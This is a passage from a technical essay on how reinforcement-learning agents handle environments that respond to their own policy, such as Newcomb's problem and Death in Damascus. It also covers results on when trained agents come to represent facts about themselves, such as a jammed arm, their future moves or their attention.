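A policy is ratifiable if the agent could not do better by taking a different action while the environment continued to respond to the original policy. Formally, let q_π(a | s) be the expected return from action a in state s when the environment responds to π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in each state, it takes only actions with the highest q_π. This can be very different from being the best policy:

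| Game | Ratifiable policies and their values | Best policy and its value |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two boxes: 1,000 | Always one box: 1,000,000 |
| Heads or tails | Even mixture: 0.5 | Even mixture: 0.5 |
| Coordination with a copy | Always a: 2; always b: 1; a with probability 1/3: 0.67 | Always a: 2 |

In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, the other player draws an action from the agent's own policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ.

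Bell and colleagues studied model-free agents that estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be strongly ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting. Otherwise some other action would have a higher value, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the agent would shift toward that action. The result covers Q-learning and Sarsa with a table of values, if the agent keeps exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent can only converge to taking both boxes.

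An agent that stops exploring early can settle on more policies. The proof then requires only that the actions it keeps taking have equal values, which is trivially true of any deterministic policy. The agent may keep taking one box because it no longer tries the alternative. Even this weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the first of two actions always earns 1 more than the second, but both lose 100 × (p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of the first action. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and is worth about 0.50. The only strongly ratifiable policy takes it every time and is worth −24.

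Every environment that responds continuously to the policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but an agent may never reach it. An ε-greedy agent takes the action it ranks highest, except when it explores at random with a small probability ε. It therefore cannot settle on an even mixture in Death in Damascus. It might visit both cities equally often over its lifetime and still do badly, because Death knows which city the agent currently prefers.

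Softmax agents choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and they favor the highest-valued action more strongly as a "temperature" setting falls. In a version of Death in Damascus where the best policy is to flee with probability 2/3, these agents reliably learned that policy when the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action game in which learning pushes the agent away from the only ratifiable policy, and proved that a softmax agent almost surely never converges to it. They suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the agent's own policy, when the reward is 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In their experiments with this game, agents kept switching between moves.

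Bell and colleagues leave model-based agents for future work, but their argument also applies to a simple one. An agent that repeatedly fits a one-step model to its current behaviour, then shifts towards the action with the highest estimated value, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. If it chooses heads 60% of the time, the estimated values are 0.4 for heads and 0.6 for tails, so it switches to always choosing tails and earns 0. After some exploration, heads has the higher estimated value again. Earlier data from other policies may help the agent in Newcomb's problem, but that data loses influence if the agent settles on one policy and refits only to recent rounds.

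Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) report in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* that unmodified algorithms reach the maximum-expected-utility solution in Newcomb's problem, which usually means taking one box. This is compatible with Bell and colleagues' theorem if the predictor's guess depends on the agent's action rather than its policy.

Agents that assign values to whole policies avoid the difficulty. The evolution strategy that avoided the whisky in Langlois and Everitt's experiment compares the total rewards of different policies, so it should also learn to take one box, provided the predictor responds to each policy the strategy tries.

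### Choosing whole policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies directly. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. It separates uncertainty that an agent can express in probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities. The agent averages over the first kind, assumes the worst about the second, and picks the policy with the highest guaranteed expected reward.

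In their Newcomb experiment the boxes hold 10 and 1. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box, and predicts one box with probability

$$p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$$

where α is its accuracy. Raising p from 0 to 1 adds 10 × (2α − 1) from the opaque box and gives up the 1 in the transparent box, so one box is best when α is above 0.55. The agent evaluated a set of candidate policies and chose the best one at each accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues report that it also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game, including mixtures where the game required them.

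The agent had nothing to learn because the experimenters gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It also had no Knightian uncertainty in this experiment, so its worst-case rule reduced to an ordinary expected value. It succeeded because its world model takes the policy as an input. An ordinary planner with the same model and the same set of policies would make the same choices.

The worst-case rule can help even with fixed models, but not in every game. Suppose the heads-or-tails agent has two fixed models, one in which the predictor always guesses heads and one in which it always guesses tails. The worst-case value is the smaller of q and 1 − q. This is highest at q = 0.5, so the agent tosses a fair coin, which protects it from exploitation, and correctly expects 0.5. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full in one model and empty in the other. The worst case is always the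 empty box, so the agent takes both boxes and earns 1,000. Neither fixed model includes the predictor's reward for committing to take only the opaque box.

Other experiments in the same paper tested the rule when the agent's knowledge was poor. The agent chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% of worlds to be risky. A Bayesian agent with the correct expectation did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its reward. Its median regret, the expected reward it missed compared with the best policy, was 39.6, against 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent.

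### An agent that predicts its own actions

In Saurous and colleagues' framework, an embedded agent predicts its own actions jointly with its observations. Its hypotheses, called "universes", each specify both how the agent acts and what it observes as a result. After acting, but before seeing the outcome, the agent raises the probability of the universes in which it was likely to act that way, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about the world only on what it observes. The embedded agent evaluates an action by what it expects to observe given that it takes that action. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because the action counts as evidence as well as a cause.

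The difference matters when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against what may be a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An ordinary agent defects because this earns 1 more whatever the other player does. With these payoffs, Saurous and colleagues' agent cooperates once it believes the other player is more likely than not a copy, because its own cooperation is then good evidence that the other will cooperate too.

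Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that the other player is a copy of itself, and expects an unrelated player to match each of its moves with probability 0.5. Both players defect at first. After three matching moves, the probability of a copy is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125) = 0.47. After four it is 0.64, and from then on both cooperate. If the agent started with too low a probability, it could defect forever. Saurous and colleagues argue that the starting probability should be high because a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

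The self-model can also help the agent anticipate its own learning. In versions that plan only a few steps ahead, as MuZero does, the agent uses its self-model to predict what it will do after those steps. The self-model learns from a history in which the agent keeps improving, so it can predict further improvement, whereas an ordinary value function predicts returns as if the current policy will stay the same.

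Joint prediction can also lead an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, depending on how uncertain it is about its own policy. The formula for data from several policies applies again, with p̄ and Var(p) now describing the agent's beliefs about its policy. If the agent thinks it always takes one box or always takes two but does not know which, its action reveals its policy, and the expected payoff is 999,000 higher for one box. If it knows that it is tossing a fair coin, the variance is zero and the expected payoff is 1,000 higher for two boxes. This calculation extends the framework and is not one of its published results.

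The same reasoning suggests that joint prediction does not solve the heads-or-tails game. When the agent plans, it reduces its beliefs to a prediction for each action after each history. In a single round this gives one expected reward for heads and one for tails, so the value of a policy is again linear in q and the agent sees no advantage in mixing the two actions. Saurous and colleagues mention a version of evidential decision theory that evaluates whole policies, but set it aside as hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

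The framework's guarantees rest on strong assumptions, including that the agent gives some probability to the true universe, which contains the agent itself. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet when agents model each other, because adding one agent's policy to another's hypotheses can change the second agent's best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solved the problem for agents that do not include themselves in their models, using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Saurous and colleagues extend this approach and add their own alternative, but their ideal agents are uncomputable and must all share the same oracle.

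The agent must also give every action some probability, to avoid the division by zero that Emmy ran into with the two bills. Even then, an agent can accurately predict what it does and still make bad decisions. For example, it may believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and so never learn that this is wrong. Saurous and colleagues prove that outside simple repeated games, suitable beliefs of this kind can make any set of deterministic policies stable.

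Current systems share part of this design. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learning a world model and a policy together as one of three main approaches to building such agents. Saurous and colleagues note that large sequence models already predict both actions and observations. But these models learn from batches of past data instead of by exact Bayesian updating, so the guarantees do not apply to them.

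A fixed model can sometimes produce the same behaviour. Saurous and colleagues show that an ordinary agent also learns to cooperate if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies its action. The hypothesis is false, because the other player chooses independently, but it predicts the right rewards when both players are the same. The fixed model of Newcomb's problem works in the same way. Saurous and colleagues object that an ordinary agent has little reason to give such an odd hypothesis much weight.

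### Giving the model the policy as an input

A more direct remedy is to add a description of the policy to the model's inputs. In the heads-or-tails game, the description is the single number q. An agent that tries q = 0, 0.5 and 1 for long enough will measure average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0. A model that fits a parabola through these points predicts the average reward of every policy correctly, including 0.42 for q = 0.3 and the maximum at q = 0.5. In Newcomb's problem the model only has to fit a straight line, so two policies are enough.

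Harb and colleagues (2020) worked on learning to predict expected return as a function of the policy, but they did not test this in environments that respond to the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues write that the approach avoids the failures of ordinary value learning in principle, though its practicality remains to be seen.

The training data would have to include several policies, each used long enough for the environment to respond to it. This is easy with a simulated predictor but slow with human drivers, who may need months to notice that a fleet has become more aggressive. If the fleet changes its driving style every morning, the drivers in the data still expect a mixture of styles.

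A neural network's policy may also depend on millions of weights, so the model would need a short description of the policy, such as its action probabilities in a few test situations. As with merged states, a model that receives the same description for two policies with different values must get the value of at least one wrong. The description can omit habits that affect neither the agent's results nor the environment's response. For the fleet, it might have to include how often the cars give way, but not which radio station they play.

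Finally, the planner has to search over policies instead of actions. With ten states, two actions and eleven possible probabilities for the first action in each state, there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, policies to compare. Bell and colleagues expect that in most real environments only some parts respond to the policy, which could make the search much smaller. A car's brakes, for instance, work the same way whatever other drivers expect the car to do, so only the part of the model that predicts those drivers needs the policy as an input.

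As with an ordinary model, the planner supplies the policy, so the model does not need to contain information about which policy the agent follows. But the planner has to supply the policy that others are responding to. If a fleet has just received new software and other drivers still expect the old behaviour, the model will make the wrong prediction when given the new policy.

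## When a task forces an agent to represent itself

An argument that competent agents must represent themselves needs four premises:

1. An agent that does well on a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the transitions those goals involve.
2. Some of those transitions depend on self-relevant variables, which are facts about the agent's behaviour, parameters or vulnerabilities that could affect its reward.
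3. Training supplies a signal that puts those variables into the model.
4. No cheaper substitute does as well.

Published theorems establish much of premise 1. They don't address the agent's knowledge of itself, so applying them to self-relevant variables is mostly inference. Whether the other three premises hold depends on the task.

### What competence requires an agent to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal and acts to achieve it, instead of maximising a single reward. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance,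 where δ is its failure rate. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the state in full and can get from any state to any other.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out each transition probability P from its choices alone. For n greater than 1, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

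If P is 0.8, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 10%, the estimate is within 0.06 of the truth. A failure rate of 50% only widens this to 0.08.

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose the workshop agent's arm jams with probability 0.2 each time it services a machine, and the agent can always free it. Someone asks the agent to carry out ten services and lets it choose between two ways to succeed, "at most r jams" and "more than r jams". Each choice requires a different first action, which reveals the agent's bet. When r is 1, "more than r" comes true 62% of the time, so an ideal agent chooses it. When r is 2, "at most r" comes true 68% of the time, so the agent switches. The switch at 2 jams in 10 gives an estimate of 0.2 for the jam probability. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

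This requirement doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce a good machine at the next step, but not how likely the action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal of this kind and whose choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but its proof uses only n of those goals. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal depth the agents could handle.

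*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions partly at random, provided its failure rate is below one half, and it may receive observations that don't identify the state. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler bets are enough when the agent is deterministic. In the workshop, one could ask the agent to choose between "the arm jams at the next service" and "the arm works seven times in a row". An ideal agent prefers the seven successes, which have a probability of 0.21, but it would prefer the jam to eight successes, which have a probability of 0.17. These two choices alone place the probability of a jam between 0.188 and 0.203.

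The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true state, which the agent may never see. In the proof, the agent places its bet with its first action and then moves at random until the bet is settled, possibly without ever knowing whether it won. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to observations instead, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. So if wear in the agent's motor is hidden, goals about visible results require the agent to know only what eventually shows in those results. The theorem might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

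Even the strongest version of the theorem implies little about the agent itself. It covers the consequences of each action, not which actions the agent tends to take. It also treats the agent's policy as fixed. If the state includes a fact about the agent, such as whether its arm has jammed, the theorem applies to that fact only when the condition is reversible. A permanent jam violates the assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other, and gradual wear violates the assumption that the transition probabilities never change.

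The bound also does not rule out a competent agent that treats rare events as impossible. If the arm jams 1% of the time, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% allow an error of 0.015, which is larger than the probability of a jam.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A probe might not find the information in the latent state. The theorem also requires a different kind of competence from MuZero's, because MuZero learns to maximise one reward and never has to succeed at goals such as jamming its own arm.

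### When the missing fact is about the agent

Transitions depend on the agent's own condition in some tasks, such as the whisky world or controlling a robot with a weak leg, but not in others, such as Go. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small test of such a dependence called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and an instruction specifies whether the agent should go to the upper or the lower end. In some episodes, the agent's up and down controls are swapped without warning, so the correct button at the fork depends on how the agent's own commands take effect.

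An agent without memory reached the correct end in 19% of episodes. It would have reached 50% by always choosing the same button, but it often wavered at the fork because the two kinds of episode taught it contradictory lessons. Agents with some memory succeeded in 75–88% of episodes, and a memoryless agent that was told about the swap always succeeded.

Probes on the agents' internal states showed when the information entered memory. On the first visit to the fork, no probe could tell whether the controls were swapped, because nothing in the corridor depended on it. After an agent with memory had entered one arm and come back, probes were right at least 97% of the time, while probes on the memoryless agent stayed at chance. An agent can detect the swap when it sees itself in the wrong arm, but the view back at the fork is the same as before, so it needs memory to retain what it found out.

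Yamin and colleagues also prove that competent agents must have such a memory. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state. Every good policy reaches that state with probability at least ρ, by time T at the latest, and a wrong action there costs at least Δ. If the agent loses at most ε in either environment compared with the best policy for it, the distributions of its memory on arrival differ by at least

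$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{T}\,\Delta}$$

on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If good policies always reach the state, a wrong action costs 1, the agent loses at most 0.1 and discounting is negligible, the difference is at least 0.8. The best policy for each environment is one that already knows which environment it is in. The theorem therefore has no force if the agent has had no chance to find out.

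Under this theorem an agent may merge environments that have the same best actions. Value equivalence is stricter, because a model cannot merge states with different values. Suppose cold weather stiffens the workshop agent's joints and halves every reward. All the values halve, but the best policy stays the same. A value-equivalent model has to distinguish stiff joints from loose ones, while an agent can be perfectly competent without doing so.

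In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result for agents that only do well on average. These agents bet on whether an outcome will follow a given sequence of actions. Suppose servicing repairs a worn machine with probability 0.9 if the arm works and 0.1 if it has jammed, and the two cases are equally common. An agent that can tell the cases apart wins 90% of its bets on the repair, while one whose memory merges them wins only 50%, a loss of 44% relative to the best possible. But if such pairs make up only 1% of the test situations, the average loss is about 0.4%, so an agent can merge them and still score well overall.

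Nayebi stresses that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test. KataGo's weakness to ring attacks fits this, because games against a copy of itself rarely tested that weakness.

Premise 2 is hardest to satisfy for facts about the agent's behaviour. A planner that chooses all its future actions normally doesn't need to predict them. It does need to if it can't plan to the end of the task, if something may interfere with its choices, or if others respond to its policy.

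### Whether training installs the variable

A model may fail to learn a variable even when it would be useful. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, separates three things that have to go right. Reachability is whether the training signals contain enough information to identify the variable. Admission is whether a simple probe can then read it out of the latent state. Assignment is which source the model relies on when it could have learned the variable from several.

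In the main experiments, four slowly changing numbers determined part of an image, and a more conspicuous distractor filled much of the rest. A linear probe on the image could recover the four numbers with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Vakalis trained world models in the style of DreamerV3, an agent whose model learns partly by reconstructing its observations, and added another prediction target.

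Probes on the latent state recovered the four numbers with an R² of only 0.10 when the target was a single value, a weighted sum of the four, and 0.765 when the target was all four numbers. The two models also differed in how they represented the target, so this comparison is not decisive. Vakalis therefore varied only the number of independent targets, from one to four, and each model learned to represent as many of the variables as it had targets. Giving a single target more weight did not make the model represent a second variable. The same pattern held when the targets went through the part of the model that predicts values.

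A set of value functions can therefore teach a model more than one value function can. The workshop shows why. Suppose that the arm may have jammed permanently, and compare the values of two policies, with a discount factor of 0.5:

| Situation | Service when worn | Never service | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, working arm | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Worn machine, working arm | 6 | 4 | 2 |
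| Good machine, jammed arm | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| Worn machine, jammed arm | 0 | 4 | −4 |

If the latent state contains only the value of servicing worn machines, it still holds information about the arm, because all four situations have different values. But a linear probe would fail to recover it. When the situations are ordered by value, the arm alternates between jammed and working, starting with jammed, so no single cut-off separates the two conditions. If the latent state contains both policies' values, the difference between them is positive exactly when the arm works.

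Vakalis cautions that a single reward can supply more than one independent target if it depends non-linearly on the state. Extra targets can also be unnecessary if the image already shows the relevant information. When all four numbers were plainly visible in every observation, the model learned to represent them from reconstruction alone, and adding a value target did not help. MuZero does not reconstruct observations, so it depends more on its other targets. Its policy target could help with the jammed arm, because once the search has learned to stop servicing after a jam, the network has different choices to predict.

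A model may not represent a variable even when its observations contain enough information to infer it. In another environment, a hidden coefficient determined how strongly each observation depended on the one before. No single observation revealed it, but a simple calculation on successive observations recovered it with an R² of 0.81. Vakalis trained models only to predict what came next, and probes found no trace of the coefficient in their internal states. Using the coefficient would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3%. Vakalis then added an output trained to predict the coefficient, and in one run the R² rose to 0.78. In a second run, the model memorised its training episodes instead, until Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight.

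This was an exploratory result in one environment, but a slow loss of motor strength would pose the same problem for a model. The loss can be detected only from the relation between successive observations and commands, and accounting for it may barely improve the average prediction.

In the experiments on assignment, Vakalis made a variable available both directly in each frame and indirectly, through the way the system responded to known inputs over time. Surprisingly, the model relied on the frame every time, even when Vakalis made the indirect source more damaging to lose. The indirect source was good enough by itself, with an R² of 0.90 when Vakalis removed the direct one.

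None of these variables described the agent, and all the environments were artificial. If the same preference holds for variables that do describe the agent, a robot whose camera shows its jammed arm during training may never learn to infer a jam from failed commands. It would then miss a jam hidden from the camera.

Chance also affects what a model learns. In one borderline setting, Vakalis trained the same model 20 times on the same kind of data, and in nine runs it learned to extract the variable from the indirect source. Premise 3 can therefore hold for one copy of an agent and fail for another.

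### Cheaper substitutes

An agent can often cope with a fact about itself without keeping track of it, most simply by reacting to what it observes. If the camera shows the jam, the agent only needs a rule that runs the machine whenever the arm looks jammed. The policy then responds to the jam without the world model having to predict it or carry it forward.

If the camera doesn't show the jam, the agent can still react to a failed service. The table gives the value of a worn machine with a permanently jammed arm for four ways of behaving:

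| What the agent does | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying to service | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the machine once after each failed service, then tries again | 1.33 | 9.47 |
| Remembers the first failure and always runs the machine afterwards | 2 | 18 |
| Knows about the jam and runs the machine from the start | 4 | 20 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, a lasting memory is worth only 0.67 more than a reflex that uses information from one step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth almost twice as much as the reflex. The benefit of remembering the fact grows with the horizon, which fits with Richens and colleagues exempting agents that optimize only for the next step.

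Reacting to problems doesn't help if the agent has to choose before anything goes wrong, as with the whisky. Even there, Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy avoided the whisky without representing its effect. A learned aversion like this works for a task the agent has practised. But if the agent gets a new goal for which random movement does little harm, the aversion gives it no way to work out that the whisky is now safe, so learned aversions are less useful to an agent with a wide range of goals.

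Another substitute is to average over the possible states of the arm and follow whichever single policy is best overall. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a worn machine at the start, always servicing worn machines is worth 6 if the arm works and 0 if it has jammed, and always running the machine is worth 4 in both cases. If the arm has jammed in 1% of episodes, the agent should service, and it loses 4 in each of those episodes, or 0.04 on average, compared with an agent that always knows the state of its arm. If the arm has jammed in a third of episodes, both policies average 4, while the agent that knows averages 5.33. Averaging therefore loses little when the state of the arm rarely varies, and nothing when it never does.

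The agent can also retrain after a change, so that its weights suit its new condition and its latent state doesn't need to represent the change. If something about the agent changes every 10,000 steps and retraining takes 500, the agent is out of date 5% of the time, which may be acceptable. If changes come every 1,000 steps, it is out of date half the time. Retraining is also too slow if the change happens in the middle of an episode or if the first mistake is irreversible. A legged robot whose motor weakens may fall before it has the data to retrain, which is why Kumar and colleagues trained their robot to estimate such changes while walking.

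### Networks that encode their own future moves

Some networks learn to represent facts about themselves without being designed to. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned without a world model, yet it encodes where it will step and which way it will push each box. Sokoban puts strong pressure on an agent to look ahead, because pushing a box into the wrong corner can make a level unsolvable.

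Bush and colleagues found that these encoded plans improve as the agent keeps computing. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, probes decoded its future moves more and more accurately during the wait. The agent appears to extend its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to drop routes that turn out to be blocked.

They also followed the agent through the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read its future moves at a given stage, the more additional levels it solved when it had time to think. This correlation agrees with their earlier evidence that editing the plan changes the route, but it does not prove that the representation caused the improvement.

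A second case is Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program whose policy network proposes moves directly from the position, without a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) reports that, in positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activity on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

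Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that are hard to solve by rules of thumb, so the 92% figure does not apply to ordinary positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead. A network may therefore represent a good continuation and still play a different move.

The two cases differ in what the network encodes. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the moves the Sokoban agent actually made, including its mistakes. Jenner and colleagues' probe predicted the best moves, which match the network's own only when it plays well. Neither result shows that a network represents its habits as habits, since the encoded moves may be intentions rather than predictions of its own behavior.

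### Agents that learn where their attention is

Attention is a cleaner case, because where an agent is attending is a fact about its own processing. According to Attention Schema Theory, the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, called an attention schema. In 2021, Wilterson and Graziano built such a model into an artificial agent and found that it was essential for the task. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), Piefke, Doerig and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn one by itself.

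In the task, a ball, shown as a black pixel, falls down a grid and the agent has to catch it with a paddle. At every step, each pixel outside the agent's attention window also turns black with a fixed probability, so the agent can easily lose the ball if it loses track of its window. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, but it can freely move a marker on a separate input. It could use the marker to keep track of its window, as a reader uses a finger to keep their place in a line of text.

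With a noise probability of 0.5, the agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for keeping the ball inside its window and 1.73 out of 2 for catching it. When Piefke and colleagues made the marker move at random, the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. An agent without a marker did not learn the task in a similar amount of training.

The agent had learned to use the marker to keep track of its attention. A separate network could locate the centre of the window 60% of the time from the picture alone, and 81% of the time when it also saw the marker. The marker followed the window's movements only roughly, but a built-in exact copy worked no better.

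The marker mattered most at intermediate levels of noise. When the noise probability was 1, everything outside the window was black, so the agent could see where its window was, and random marker movements did little harm. The marker still contained some information about the window at this setting, so an agent can also represent a fact about itself that it hardly needs. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

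In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues built models of attention into groups of agents that learn together. In their preliminary results, agents performed best when the model acted as a recurrent internal control on attention. This suggests that such a model can be useful in social tasks too, but because the researchers built it in, the experiment does not show that agents would develop one themselves by learning the tasks.

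### Conditions for self-representation

The theorems and experiments support four conditions under which a task puts pressure on an agent to represent a fact about itself:

- The fact varies during training. Otherwise the agent can build a fixed allowance for it into its weights.
- It changes the ranking of the agent's actions, often enough and by enough to matter. Stiff joints that halve every reward do not, although a value-equivalent model would still have to register them.
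- The agent can infer it in time to act on it. In ForkWorld this becomes possible only after the agent has tried one of the arms.
- No reflex already handles it. An agent that can see its attention window, or its jammed arm, has little need to keep track of it internally.

These conditions make a representation more likely but do not guarantee it. In 11 of Vakalis's 20 runs, for example, the agent did not learn the variable.

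The workshop needs only small changes to meet all four. In the modified version, the arm jams in a third of the training episodes and stays out of the camera's view, and the discount factor is 0.9. After one failed service, the agent does best to run the machine from then on, which requires remembering the failure. Adding the values of several policies to the training targets should help the model learn to distinguish a jammed arm from a working one. If it does, the arm's condition should be recoverable from the latent state and used in planning, even many steps after the failure.
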